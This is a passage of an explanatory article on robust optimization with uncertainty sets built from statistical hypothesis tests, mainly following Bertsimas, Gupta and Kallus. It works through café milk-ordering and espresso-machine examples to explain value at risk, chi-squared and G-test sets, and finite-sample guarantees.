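# Data-driven uncertainty sets calibrated by statistical hypothesis tests

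## What an uncertainty set is and what a hypothesis test contributes

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions that depend on quantities not yet known. The decision maker specifies a set of values the unknown quantity might take, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, date the first published study to 1973. The field grew quickly only from the late 1990s, when new theory coincided with much faster algorithms for convex problems (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, 2010). In most of that work, modellers chose the set using judgement and assumptions. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, proposed building it from samples instead,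 using statistical hypothesis tests to determine how large it must be.

### A constraint that must hold for a whole set of values

Take a café that orders milk each evening for the next day. Let $x$ be the litres it orders and $u$ the litres its customers will want. The café avoids running out if $u - x \le 0$. Requirements of this kind have the general form $f(u, x) \le 0$, where $x$ is the decision and $u$ is the uncertain parameter. Since $u$ is unknown in the evening, the café cannot check the requirement directly. The robust version asks for more:

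$$f(u, x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U,$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty set. Among the orders that pass, the café takes the cheapest.

Suppose demand over the last ten days was 48, 54, 44, 62, 50, 46, 56, 40, 52 and 48 litres. If $U$ runs from 46 to 54, the café orders 54 litres and would have run out on two of those ten days. If $U$ runs from 0 to 120, it orders 120 litres and pours away 70 on an average day. The method gives no indication that either choice is poor. Gorissen and colleagues list among the field's basic assumptions that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the true value lies inside the set.

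Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis traced the same trade-off in an investment problem with ten assets and 300 months of past returns. They maximized expected return while requiring that the portfolio lose no money for any return in the set, and repeated this for three shapes of set at 200 sizes each. Bigger sets generally gave a lower expected return and a smaller chance of loss. Solving all 600 problems took under ten minutes. Minimizing the probability of loss directly, at only eight levels of return, took about 5.2 hours and lowered that probability by at most 2–3%. Perturbing the returns by up to 1% then raised the loss probability of the directly optimized portfolios by as much as 5–6%. Using the sets therefore took far less computing time and sacrificed little performance, but someone still had to choose their size.

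### How modellers chose sets before data did

The simplest uncertainty set is a box, which gives each unknown a lower and an upper bound. It includes the case where every unknown takes its worst value at once. If a chain of 100 cafés shares one delivery, and each café's demand may differ from its forecast by up to 10 litres, the chain must order 1,000 litres above the forecast total to cover that case.

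Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim shrank the box in 2004 by limiting the sum of the deviations to a budget that the decision maker picks. If the chain allows for the equivalent of 30 cafés at their upper limit, the margin falls to 300 litres. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) still counts this budgeted set among the most popular in practice, including in inventory planning.

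Assumptions about randomness can shrink a set further and attach a probability to it. Gorissen and colleagues describe smaller sets for cases where the modeller knows that the errors are symmetric, or knows their moments (averages of their powers, such as the mean and the variance). *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) reproduces a standard result for independent errors with mean zero. Each error is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $U$ contains the error vectors of length at most $\Omega$. A constraint that is linear in the errors and holds throughout $U$ then holds in reality with probability at least $1 - \exp(-\Omega^2/2)$. For 90%, the chain needs $\Omega \approx 2.15$, which gives a margin of about 215 litres instead of 1,000. This reduction depends on the errors being independent. If a hot afternoon raises demand for iced coffee in every town, the errors are not independent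 and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

### Two probabilities, epsilon and alpha

Samples can partly replace assumptions, but they add a second source of error. Even a very good order fails on some days because demand varies. The violation level $\epsilon$ is the highest probability of such a failure, on a new draw of $u$, that the decision maker will tolerate. The sample used to build the set may also be unrepresentative, in which case the order fails more often than $\epsilon$ allows. The tolerated probability of getting such a sample is $\alpha$, and $1 - \alpha$ is the confidence level.

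The second problem arises if the café orders the most it sold on any of ten recorded days. If the days are independent, the probability that none of them is among the busiest tenth of all days is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. When that happens, the order falls short on more than one day in ten. This rule therefore keeps the failure probability within $\epsilon = 10\%$ with only about 65% confidence.

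Written out, the guarantee nests one probability inside the other:

$$\Pr_{\text{sample}}\Big(\Pr_{u}\big(f(u, x) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\epsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability is taken over new values of $u$ with the decision $x$ held fixed, and the outer probability over the samples the decision maker might have used to compute $x$.

"With confidence $1-\alpha$, the decision holds with probability $1-\epsilon$" means that if many people each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, on average at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them would get a decision that fails no more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. A particular decision may still fail more often than that, and the guarantee does not limit how often.

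With $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both at 10%, the chance that a café draws a sample, places its order and then runs out the next day is at most 19%. This is the 10% chance of a bad sample, where running out might be certain, plus 10% of the remaining 90%. More data lets the café lower $\alpha$, or keep $\alpha$ and shrink the set. Demand still varies however much data the café has, so a smaller $\epsilon$ always means ordering more milk.

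### A hypothesis test and its confidence region

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether a sample is inconsistent with a claim, called the null hypothesis, about the distribution that produced it. The analyst uses the claim and the sample to compute a test statistic, a number that grows as the two disagree more, and rejects the claim if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold so that the probability of rejecting a true claim is at most $\alpha$.

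Student's t-test handles claims about a mean. For a claimed mean $\mu_0$ the statistic, in the form that NIST's *T Test* gives, is

$$T = \frac{|\hat\mu - \mu_0|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the sample mean, $\hat\sigma$ the sample standard deviation and $N$ the number of observations. (The manuscript of *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* prints $\hat\sigma\sqrt{N}$ in the denominator. That is a slip, and it would make the test less able to reject anything as data accumulate.)

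The café's ten days have mean 50 and standard deviation 6.32, so the denominator is $6.32/\sqrt{10} = 2$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and ten observations, the threshold is 2.262. The claim that average demand is 45 litres gives $T = 5/2 = 2.5$, so the test rejects it. A claim of 46 gives $T = 2$ and is not rejected. The test rejects no mean within $2.262 \times 2 \approx 4.5$ litres of 50, so the means from 45.5 to 54.5 remain. They form the confidence region of the test, which is the set of all hypotheses that the test does not reject on the data at hand. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that non-rejection shows only that the data are not unusual under a claim, which is also true of many rival claims, such as 46 and 54 here.

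The region also does not directly describe tomorrow's demand. On four of the ten days, the café sold an amount outside it. If demand is normal with the mean and spread of the sample, a café that ordered 54.5 litres because "the 95% interval ends there" would run out on roughly a quarter of days. This is the most common way of confusing $\alpha$ with $\epsilon$. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that students, researchers and clinicians widely read confidence intervals as forecasts. In one of those studies, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognized that all six statements about an interval were false.

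Even the average of a repeat sample falls inside a 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time under ideal conditions, which is less often than people expect. The repeat average has its own error, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one alone.

### From values to distributions

Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus base their constructions on a slightly wider sense of "confidence region", meaning the set of all probability distributions that fit the test's prior assumptions and that the test does not reject. For the t-test, which assumes normal data, this region contains every normal distribution with a mean between 45.5 and 54.5. A set of distributions is called an ambiguity set, while an uncertainty set contains possible values of $u$, here amounts of milk. However, Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) note in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*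 that a set of values is sometimes called by either name.

By construction, the region contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the sample if the test's assumptions hold. Those assumptions might not hold for the café. If weekends are busier than weekdays, the ten days are not independent draws from one distribution, and the 95% guarantee is no longer justified.

The t-test region is also too loose to determine an order. It restricts the mean but not the spread, so it includes a normal distribution with a mean of 50 litres and a standard deviation of 1,000 litres, and no sensible order could cover such variable demand. A test used to size an uncertainty set must also restrict the high end of demand. The set is then built from the worst-case value at risk (the level that $u$, or a weighted sum of its components, exceeds with probability at most $\epsilon$) over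 all the distributions that the test does not reject.

Any set of plausible distributions with guaranteed coverage is the confidence region of some hypothesis test. Suppose a rule turns each sample into a set $C$ of distributions, and $C$ contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whichever distribution that is. Define a test that rejects a candidate distribution whenever it is not in $C$. This test rejects the true distribution with probability at most $\alpha$, so it is valid at level $\alpha$, and the candidates it does not reject are exactly the members of $C$. Statisticians call this correspondence the duality of tests and confidence regions, and Kempthorne (2015) proves it in both directions in *Testing Hypotheses II*.

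The duality makes available a century of experience with which tests are good at rejecting wrong distributions. It does not guarantee a useful region, because a test that never rejects corresponds to a region that contains every distribution and so has perfect coverage. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus applied the duality to an existing method that uses a general-purpose inequality to bound the distance between the true mean and the sample mean. In their example with 100 data points and $\alpha = 10\%$, the inequality gave a radius of 3.814. They then treated the bound as a test and recomputed its threshold with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the statistic varies. This reduced the radius to 0.262. Bootstrap thresholds are strictly valid only in the limit of large samples, although the researchers consider them accurate enough in practice.

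### What a guarantee can attach to

A data-driven guarantee can apply to the distribution, the next outcome or the cost of the decision. A test's confidence region gives a guarantee about the distribution. Hong and colleagues give one about the next outcome. They build $U$ so that, with confidence $1-\alpha$, a new $u$ falls inside it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and they set its size using held-out data. Any decision that is feasible for every $u$ in $U$ has the same guarantee, because it can fail only when $u$ falls outside $U$.

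The converse does not hold, as both they and Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus point out. Suppose the café knew that demand was normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 6.32. Demand would then fall below 42 litres on a tenth of days and above 58 on another tenth, so the set from 42 to 58 would contain only 80% of outcomes. But the set is large enough for $\epsilon = 10\%$ with any constraint that is linear in $u$, because a linear constraint that holds from 42 to 58 can fail below 42 or above 58, but not both. If the set had to contain 90% of outcomes, the café would order more milk than its target requires.

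A guarantee on cost directly addresses what the café cares about. If spoiled milk and lost customers both cost money, the café may want a figure that tomorrow's total loss will exceed with probability at most $\epsilon$, regardless of whether demand itself falls inside some set.

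## From a chi-squared test to an uncertainty set

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, by Bertsimas and colleagues (first submitted in August 2013), gives a recipe for turning a test's confidence region, which is a set of distributions, into the set of values that a robust constraint needs. The recipe is easiest to follow when the unknown quantity has only a few possible values, because a textbook test then applies and most of the arithmetic can be done by hand.

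Suppose a café has four espresso machines, and let $u$ be the number that break in a week. In 100 recorded weeks, $u$ was 0 in 60 weeks, 1 in 30, and 4 in the other 10, when a power surge broke all the machines. The café pays in advance for enough technician time to repair $x$ machines, where $x$ need not be a whole number. It wants $u - x \le 0$ to hold with violation level $\epsilon = 20\%$ and confidence 90%, so $\alpha = 10\%$.

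### Value at risk and the support function

With several uncertain quantities, $u$ is a vector, and a linear constraint limits a weighted sum $v \cdot u$ of its components. The value at risk of that sum is the lowest level that it stays within with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$\text{VaR}_\epsilon(v) = \min\{t : \Pr(v \cdot u \le t) \ge 1-\epsilon\}.$$

If the true probabilities in the machine example equal the observed frequencies, the value at risk for $v = 1$ is 1, because only 60% of weeks have no breakdowns, while 90% have at most one.

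The support function of a set $U$ gives the largest value that the same weighted sum takes inside the set:

$$\delta^*(v \mid U) = \max_{u \in U} v \cdot u.$$

For an interval, $\delta^*(1)$ is the upper end and $\delta^*(-1)$ is minus the lower end. In more dimensions, the support function measures how far the set extends in each direction $v$. It determines a closed convex set, because the set consists of all $u$ with $v \cdot u \le \delta^*(v \mid U)$ for every $v$.

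Theorem 1 of the paper connects the two functions. Let $U$ be nonempty, convex, closed and bounded, and suppose $\delta^*(v \mid U) \ge \text{VaR}_\epsilon(v)$ in every direction $v$. Then any decision $x$ that satisfies $f(u,x) \le 0$ for all $u$ in $U$ also satisfies it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on a new draw of $u$. This holds for every $f$ that is concave in $u$, including linear functions. Concave means that the graph of $f$ never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points.

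Suppose a decision $x$ satisfies $f(u,x) \le 0$ throughout $U$. For any $t > 0$, the values of $u$ at which $f(u,x) \ge t$ lie outside $U$, and they form a convex set because $f$ is concave. Two disjoint closed convex sets, one of them bounded, have a flat boundary between them that touches neither. So there is a direction $v$ and a number $c$ such that $v \cdot u < c$ throughout $U$ and $v \cdot u > c$ wherever $f(u,x) \ge t$. Then $c$ exceeds $\delta^*(v \mid U)$, which is at least the value at risk, so $v \cdot u$ exceeds $c$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. The probability that $f(u,x) \ge t$ is therefore also at most $\epsilon$, and letting $t$ shrink to zero extends this bound to all failures.

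The condition is also necessary if the set must give the probabilistic guarantee for every linear constraint. If the support function $\delta^*(v \mid U)$ is below the value at risk in some direction $v$, the constraint $v \cdot u \le \delta^*(v \mid U)$ holds for every $u$ in $U$ but fails with probability above $\epsilon$.

Without concavity, the values that violate the constraint can surround $U$, so no single flat boundary separates them all from $U$. In the milk example with normal demand, the set from 41.9 to 58.1 litres (42 to 58 after rounding) is just large enough for $\epsilon = 10\%$ with any linear constraint. But if the dairy charges a penalty whenever demand differs from 50 litres by more than 8.1, the requirement $|u - 50| - 8.1 \le 0$ holds throughout the set and still fails on about 20% of days, because both tails violate it.

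Where concavity holds, the set can contain surprisingly little of the probability. Let $u$ consist of ten independent standard normal quantities and let $\epsilon = 10\%$. The value at risk in direction $v$ is 1.28 times the length of $v$, which is also the support function of a ball of radius 1.28. By Theorem 1, that ball is large enough, although a new $u$ lands inside it only about 0.16% of the time. A ball containing 90% of outcomes would need a radius of about 4.0.

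### Three steps from distributions to values

Theorem 1 requires the true value at risk, which nobody knows. Bertsimas and colleagues replace it with a bound over all the distributions that a test leaves standing:

1. Take the confidence region of a hypothesis test at level $\alpha$.
2. Find a convex function $g(v)$ that is at least as large as the value at risk under every distribution in the region, and that doubles when $v$ doubles.
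3. Take as $U$ the closed convex set whose support function is $g$.

Whenever the region contains the true distribution, $g$ is at least the true value at risk in every direction, so Theorem 1 applies. This proves Theorem 2, which gives the nested guarantee of confidence $1-\alpha$ and violation level $\epsilon$. The guarantee holds for all decisions simultaneously, so the café can optimize over $x$ after building $U$ without weakening the guarantee.

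Step 2 requires a convex bound because support functions are always convex, and value at risk sometimes is not. For example, if a second café has the same breakdown probabilities, independent of the first, and $\epsilon$ is lowered to 15%, each café alone has a value at risk of 1. The two together have at most two breakdowns in only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of weeks, which is below the required 85%. The next possible total is 4, so the value at risk of the total is 4. No set's support function can take these values, because if each component of $u$ is at most 1 throughout a set, their sum is at most 2.

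The usual convex substitute is conditional value at risk. Roughly speaking, it is the average of $v \cdot u$ over the worst $\epsilon$ share of cases, and so it is never below the value at risk. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute it as a minimum over a cut-off $t$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(v) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v \cdot u - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

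For the two cafés at $\epsilon = 15\%$, it is 3 for each alone and about 4.67 for the total, which is consistent with a convex set.

### The chi-squared test applied to the machines

Let the possible outcomes be $a_1, \dots, a_n$, let $\hat p_i$ be the observed frequency of outcome $i$ in $N$ observations, and let $p_i$ be its probability under some candidate distribution. Pearson's chi-squared test keeps the candidate if

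$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(p_i - \hat p_i)^2}{p_i} \le \frac{\chi^2_{n-1,\,1-\alpha}}{N},$$

where the numerator on the right is a tabulated quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For three outcomes and $\alpha = 10\%$ it is 4.605. The G-test measures the mismatch by relative entropy instead, and keeps the candidate if

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \hat p_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i} \le \frac{\chi^2_{n-1,\,1-\alpha}}{2N}.$$

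Using the worst conditional value at risk over either region as $g$ gives an explicit set. It contains every $u$ of the form

$$u = \sum_i q_i a_i, \qquad q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\epsilon},$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution and $p$ is any candidate in the region. In other words, each member of $U$ is the average outcome after someone has shifted weight toward the outcomes they fear, with no outcome's probability multiplied by more than $1/\epsilon$.

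For the machines, the upper end of the set depends on how likely a four-machine week could be. Call that probability $p$. The largest $p$ in the Pearson region comes from keeping the other two outcomes in their observed ratio of two to one, and the test then reduces to

$$\frac{(p - 0.1)^2}{p(1-p)} \le 0.04605.$$

The largest solution is $p \approx 0.183$. With $\epsilon = 20\%$, the reweighting can multiply this by five, which puts weight 0.915 on four breakages. The remaining 0.085 goes to one breakage, the next-worst outcome. The average is

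$$4 \times 0.915 + 1 \times 0.085 \approx 3.74,$$

or, written in terms of $p$, $1 + 15p$. The lower end is 0, because a week without breakages is common enough to receive all the weight. The uncertainty set is therefore about $[0, 3.74]$.

With ten times the data in the same proportions, the largest admissible $p$ falls to about 0.122 and the set shrinks to $[0, 2.83]$. As the amount of data grows, this largest $p$ tends to 0.1 and the set tends to $[0, 2.5]$. Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities would give $[0, 2.5]$ even with the original data, but would not allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

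The G-test gives $[0, 3.64]$ for 100 weeks and $[0, 2.82]$ for 1,000, so the two sets quickly become hard to tell apart. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend Pearson's version for large samples on computational grounds. Its support function is the minimum of an expression in a few auxiliary variables, roughly two per outcome, and a solver can treat these as extra decision variables. The robust constraint then becomes a second-order cone constraint, a type that standard software handles quickly, while the G-test leads to exponential terms that can cause numerical trouble. (Their manuscript puts the difference between the relative entropy and half of Pearson's sum at order $N^{-3}$, which is too optimistic. At the edge of the G-test region in this example, the difference shrinks about 24-fold when the data grow tenfold, which is much nearer to $N^{-3/2}$.)

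### What the convex bound costs

If the observed frequencies are right, the true value at risk in this example is 1, but the upper end of the set would be 2.5 even with unlimited data. No distribution in the Pearson region gives four breakages a probability above 0.183. This is below $\epsilon = 20\%$, so the worst-case value at risk over the region is also 1, and the set $[0,1]$ would carry the same guarantee at the same confidence. The upper end rises from 1 to 3.74 entirely because conditional value at risk replaces value at risk.

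The extra technician time does not make shortfalls rarer. A café that books 3.74 repairs falls short in the same weeks as a café that books 1, when all four machines break. It falls short by 0.26 of a repair instead of 3, which may be worth paying for, but the café's stated requirement did not take the size of a shortfall into account.

With a single uncertain quantity, the café could skip the convex bound, since an interval can match the value at risk in both directions. The bound is needed when $u$ has several components and the value at risk is not convex, as with the two cafés. How far the bound then exceeds the value at risk depends on the distribution. Rare outcomes far from the rest, like the power surge, widen the gap, because conditional value at risk averages over them while value at risk ignores how far out they are.

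Bertsimas and colleagues compare their sets with an approach by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, which requires the constraint to hold at every observed value of $u$. For linear constraints, this means using the smallest convex set containing the data. In the machine example, that set is $[0,4]$ once one surge has occurred, and more data never shrink it. The chi-squared set is smaller from the hundredth week on, even with the convex bound. However, the Campi–Garatti method does not need $f$ to be concave in $u$.

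### Choosing epsilon after seeing the data

The café might like to see what different violation levels cost before committing to one. The upper end of the Pearson set for several values of $\epsilon$ is:

| $\epsilon$ | 100 weeks | 1,000 weeks | Limit | True value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 20% | 3.74 | 2.83 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.83 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 40% | 2.37 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 0 |

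Theorem 2 does not cover a café that picks a row from this table, because the theorem assumes that $\epsilon$ was fixed without looking at the sample. Suppose an analyst builds five sets for five values of $\epsilon$, each from its own test with a 10% chance of error. The confidence that all five sets are valid may be close to 90% if the tests tend to err on the same samples, but it can be as low as 50% if they err on different ones. An analyst who picks the set with the lowest cost will also tend to pick one that is too small, since such sets appear to cost less. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the confidence after such a choice is in general "much less than" $1-\alpha$.

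Theorem 3 removes the problem when the confidence region does not depend on $\epsilon$. If the true distribution lies inside such a region, the sets for all values of $\epsilon$ are valid simultaneously. The chi-squared and G-test regions do not depend on $\epsilon$, so with 90% confidence every row in the 100-week column holds, and the café may choose any of them. The theorem does not allow the same freedom in choosing $\alpha$, because changing $\alpha$ changes the region.

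The result matters most for problems with several constraints. If a decision must satisfy $m$ constraints jointly with total violation level $\bar\epsilon$, giving each constraint $\bar\epsilon/m$ is safe, because the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. But equal shares are arbitrary, and a hospital might prefer to give most of $\bar\epsilon$ to a constraint that is expensive to tighten and very little to one that is cheap to tighten. Theorem 3 lets the optimizer use the data to choose the shares along with the decision, while keeping the confidence at $1-\alpha$.

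### Sets of probabilities

The chi-squared region had already served as an uncertainty set in its own right. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, which appeared in *Management Science* in 2013, treat the probabilities $p$ themselves as the uncertain parameter. They measure the distance from a candidate $p$ to the observed frequencies by a $\phi$-divergence,

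$$I_\phi(p, \hat p) = \sum_i \hat p_i\, \phi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. Their set contains every $p$ with

$$I_\phi(p,\hat p) \le \rho = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{n-1,\,1-\alpha}.$$

Choosing $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2/t$ reproduces the region of Pearson's test, and $\phi(t) = -\log t + t - 1$ reproduces that of the G-test.

A set of probabilities protects constraints on averages. Suppose the café pays a technician per repair and wants its expected weekly number of repairs to stay within budget. The observed average is 0.7 repairs a week. Over the Pearson region for 100 weeks, the average ranges from about 0.49 to 1.01, so a weekly budget for 1.01 repairs covers the true average with 90% confidence. The constraint has no $\epsilon$ because it limits the long-run average rather than the number of repairs in any particular week,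 and the café will still need four repairs in a week with a surge.

The two kinds of set belong to one family. In the formula for $U$, setting $\epsilon = 1$ forces $q_i \le p_i$. Since $q$ and $p$ both sum to one, they must be equal, and $U$ becomes the set of average outcomes under the distributions in the region. Here, that set is the interval from 0.49 to 1.01. Lowering $\epsilon$ allows more reweighting and stretches the interval toward the worst outcome. At $\epsilon = 20\%$, the interval reaches 3.74.

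Ben-Tal and colleagues also supplied the calculation that makes these sets usable. A constraint on an average, $\sum_i p_i c_i(x) \le b$, has to hold for infinitely many $p$. They proved that it does so exactly when there are numbers $\eta$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ with

$$\eta + \rho\lambda + \lambda \sum_i \hat p_i\, \phi^*\!\left(\frac{c_i(x) - \eta}{\lambda}\right) \le b,$$

where $\phi^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\,(st - \phi(t))$ is the conjugate of $\phi$. For Pearson's test, $\phi^*(s) = 2 - 2\sqrt{1-s}$ for $s$ up to 1. In the machine example, $c_i$ is the number of breakages, and $\eta = 1.20$ with $\lambda = 4.04$ makes the left side 1.01, the same worst average as before. Bertsimas and colleagues use this result inside their own proof to find the worst distribution in the Pearson region.

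The region can be smaller if a model with only $d$ free parameters generates the probabilities, because $d$ then replaces $n-1$ in the formula for $\rho$. If a one-parameter model of breakdowns fit the 60, 30 and 10 weeks exactly, for example, the chi-squared quantile would fall from 4.605 to 2.706, and the upper end of the café's set would fall from 3.74 to about 3.41. The confidence level would then depend on the model being right.

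The choice of $\phi$ matters more than the common formula for $\rho$ suggests, especially for outcomes that have not yet occurred. Suppose three machines could also break in the same week, but never did in the 100 weeks observed. With four possible outcomes, the Pearson region allows such a week a probability of up to 5.9%, and the G-test region up to 3.1%. Two other divergences that Ben-Tal and colleagues list, the modified chi-squared distance $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\phi(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, become infinite if an unobserved outcome has any probability. Every distribution in their regions therefore gives zero probability to outcomes the café has not seen, which makes these regions a poor basis for guarding against rare breakdowns.

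### Does the guarantee hold for finite samples?

In the abstract of the 2018 version, Bertsimas and colleagues describe a "strong, finite-sample probabilistic guarantee" for problems that are concave in the uncertainty. The step from region to set fits that description because Theorem 2 uses no limit or approximation. If the region contains the true distribution with probability $1-\alpha$, the set provides its probabilistic guarantee with at least that confidence for any sample size.

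The chi-squared region lacks that assurance. The quantile 4.605 comes from the distribution that the test statistic approaches as $N$ grows, and Ben-Tal and colleagues state that the confidence set is only approximately valid. With 100 observations the approximation can be quite bad for rare events, and it matters whether the error makes the region too small or too large.

If a single machine either breaks in a given week or does not, there are two outcomes and the 90% quantile is 2.706. Suppose the true probability of a breakdown is 0.2%. The machine then breaks at least once in 100 weeks with probability 18%. Even one breakdown makes the observed frequency 1%, and Pearson's test then rejects the true value. The region therefore excludes the true probability 18% of the time instead of 10%. For the café this is mostly harmless, because the error overstates the risk. It would be less harmless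 if the rare outcome were welcome, such as a week of unusually high sales.

The G-test errs in the more dangerous direction, by understating the risk of a breakdown. After 100 weeks without a breakdown, its region allows a breakdown probability of at most 1.34%. If the true probability is 1.35%, 100 clean weeks happen about 26% of the time, and the region then excludes the true value. Pearson's region allows up to 2.6% after the same record, close to the exact one-sided 90% bound of 2.3%. This is a better reason than computing speed to prefer Pearson's test here. More data do not remove the G-test's problem, which also occurs with 1,000 weeks and a breakdown probability of 0.136%.

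Ben-Tal and colleagues correct for small samples by shifting and rescaling the test statistic so that its mean and variance are closer to those of the chi-squared distribution. The corrected region is still approximate.

A region can be made valid for every sample size, but it is larger. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 weeks among three outcomes. Under a candidate $p$, the probability of observing any particular frequencies $\hat p$ is at most $\exp(-N D)$, where $D$ is the relative entropy that the G-test uses. Adding up these bounds shows that a threshold of $\log(51{,}510)/100 \approx 0.108$ keeps the chance of rejecting the true distribution below 10%. The G-test's threshold, which relies on a large-sample approximation, is 0.023. With the larger threshold, the probability of a four-machine week could be as high as 0.29, and the café's set grows to $[0,4]$, the same set it could have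 used without any data. After 1,000 weeks, the same method gives $[0, 3.41]$, while the ordinary G-test gives an upper limit of 2.82.

This bound is crude because it treats all 5,151 divisions as equally likely, each with the probability of the least extreme division that the test rejects. With only three outcomes, a computer can instead list every division and compute the exact rejection probability for each candidate distribution on a fine grid. But the number of divisions grows quickly with the number of outcomes, exceeding four trillion for ten outcomes.

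## Sets for continuous quantities, tried on a portfolio and a queue

The chi-squared test needs a short list of possible outcomes, which continuous quantities such as demand or asset returns do not have. For these, Bertsimas and colleagues build sets in the same way from other tests. The shape of each set depends on what its test compares. For example, a test that compares only means and covariances cannot rule out a skewed distribution, so its set must be wide enough to allow for skew in any direction.

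### A box from separate samples

Suppose the café counted milk sales on some days and pastry sales on others. It then has data on each product but none on how their sales vary together. Let $u$ have $d$ components, with $N$ observations of each, and sort the observations of component $i$ from smallest to largest as $\hat u_i^{(1)}, \dots, \hat u_i^{(N)}$.

Let $q$ be the value at risk of component $i$ at level $\epsilon/d$. A single observation falls below $q$ with probability at most $1-\epsilon/d$. The $k$-th smallest observation falls below $q$ only if at least $k$ of the $N$ observations do, so

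$$\Pr\big(\hat u_i^{(k)} < q\big) \le \sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j} \left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{d}\right)^{j} \left(\frac{\epsilon}{d}\right)^{N-j}.$$

Let $s$ be the smallest $k$ for which the right side is at most $\alpha/(2d)$. Then $\hat u_i^{(s)}$ is a safe upper end for the component, and by symmetry $\hat u_i^{(N-s+1)}$ is a safe lower end. There are $2d$ such ends, each wrong with probability at most $\alpha/(2d)$, so all of them are right with confidence at least $1-\alpha$. The uncertainty set is the box

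$$\hat u_i^{(N-s+1)} \le u_i \le \hat u_i^{(s)}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d.$$

The box is large enough for any weighted sum $v \cdot u$. A component $u_i$ increases the sum by moving toward its upper end if $v_i$ is positive and toward its lower end if $v_i$ is negative. It passes that end with probability at most $\epsilon/d$, so with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ none of the $d$ components does, and the sum is at most its maximum over the box. The support function of the box is therefore at least the value at risk in every direction, as the recipe requires.

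For milk and pastries with $\epsilon = \alpha = 10\%$, each end must lie beyond the 95% level, with at most a 2.5% chance of error. With 100 observations of each product, the highest has a 0.6% chance of falling below the true 95% level, and the second highest has a 3.7% chance, which is too high. So $s = 100$, and the box runs from the lowest to the highest sale on record for each product. With 1,000 observations, $s = 964$, and the café can discard the 36 highest and 36 lowest values. With fewer than 72, even the highest observation has more than a 2.5% chance of falling below the 95% level, so the café must use a limit it knows in advance, such as the size of its fridge.

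The box has three weaknesses. Its corners allow every component to take its worst value at once, because samples taken separately for each component cannot show that this is rare. The share $\epsilon/d$ also shrinks as components are added. With ten components, each end must lie beyond the 99% level with an error probability of at most 0.5%, which takes 528 observations. Finally, the test depends on $\epsilon$, so the café cannot compare boxes for several violation levels and then pick one, although it could do so with the chi-squared sets.

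### Sets for independent components

If the components are independent, the data on each one are enough to rule out the corners. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. It rejects a candidate distribution if its function differs from the sample's by more than a threshold $\Gamma$ at any value. For $d$ components, Bertsimas and colleagues run each test at significance level $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/d}$, so that all of them accept the true distributions with probability $1-\alpha$. With two components, 100 observations and $\alpha = 10\%$, $\Gamma$ is about 0.13.

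The worst distribution in such a band takes a share $\Gamma$ of probability away from one end of the sample and puts it at the far end of the possible range. The modeller therefore has to know that range. To bound the value at risk, the researchers use an inequality from 2006 by Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro:

$$\text{VaR}_\epsilon(v) \le \inf_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^d \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{v_i u_i/\lambda}\big] \right\}.$$

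In the resulting set, each component of $u$ is a weighted average of its observations and the ends of its range. The weights can differ from those of a distribution at the edge of the band, but the relative entropy of these changes, summed over all components, may not exceed $\log(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 10\%$ this limit is 2.3. Moving milk demand all the way to its upper limit requires $\log(1/0.13)$, or about 2.0, so the set allows it. Moving both milk and pastries to their limits requires 4.0, so the set reaches the end of each range but excludes the corners.

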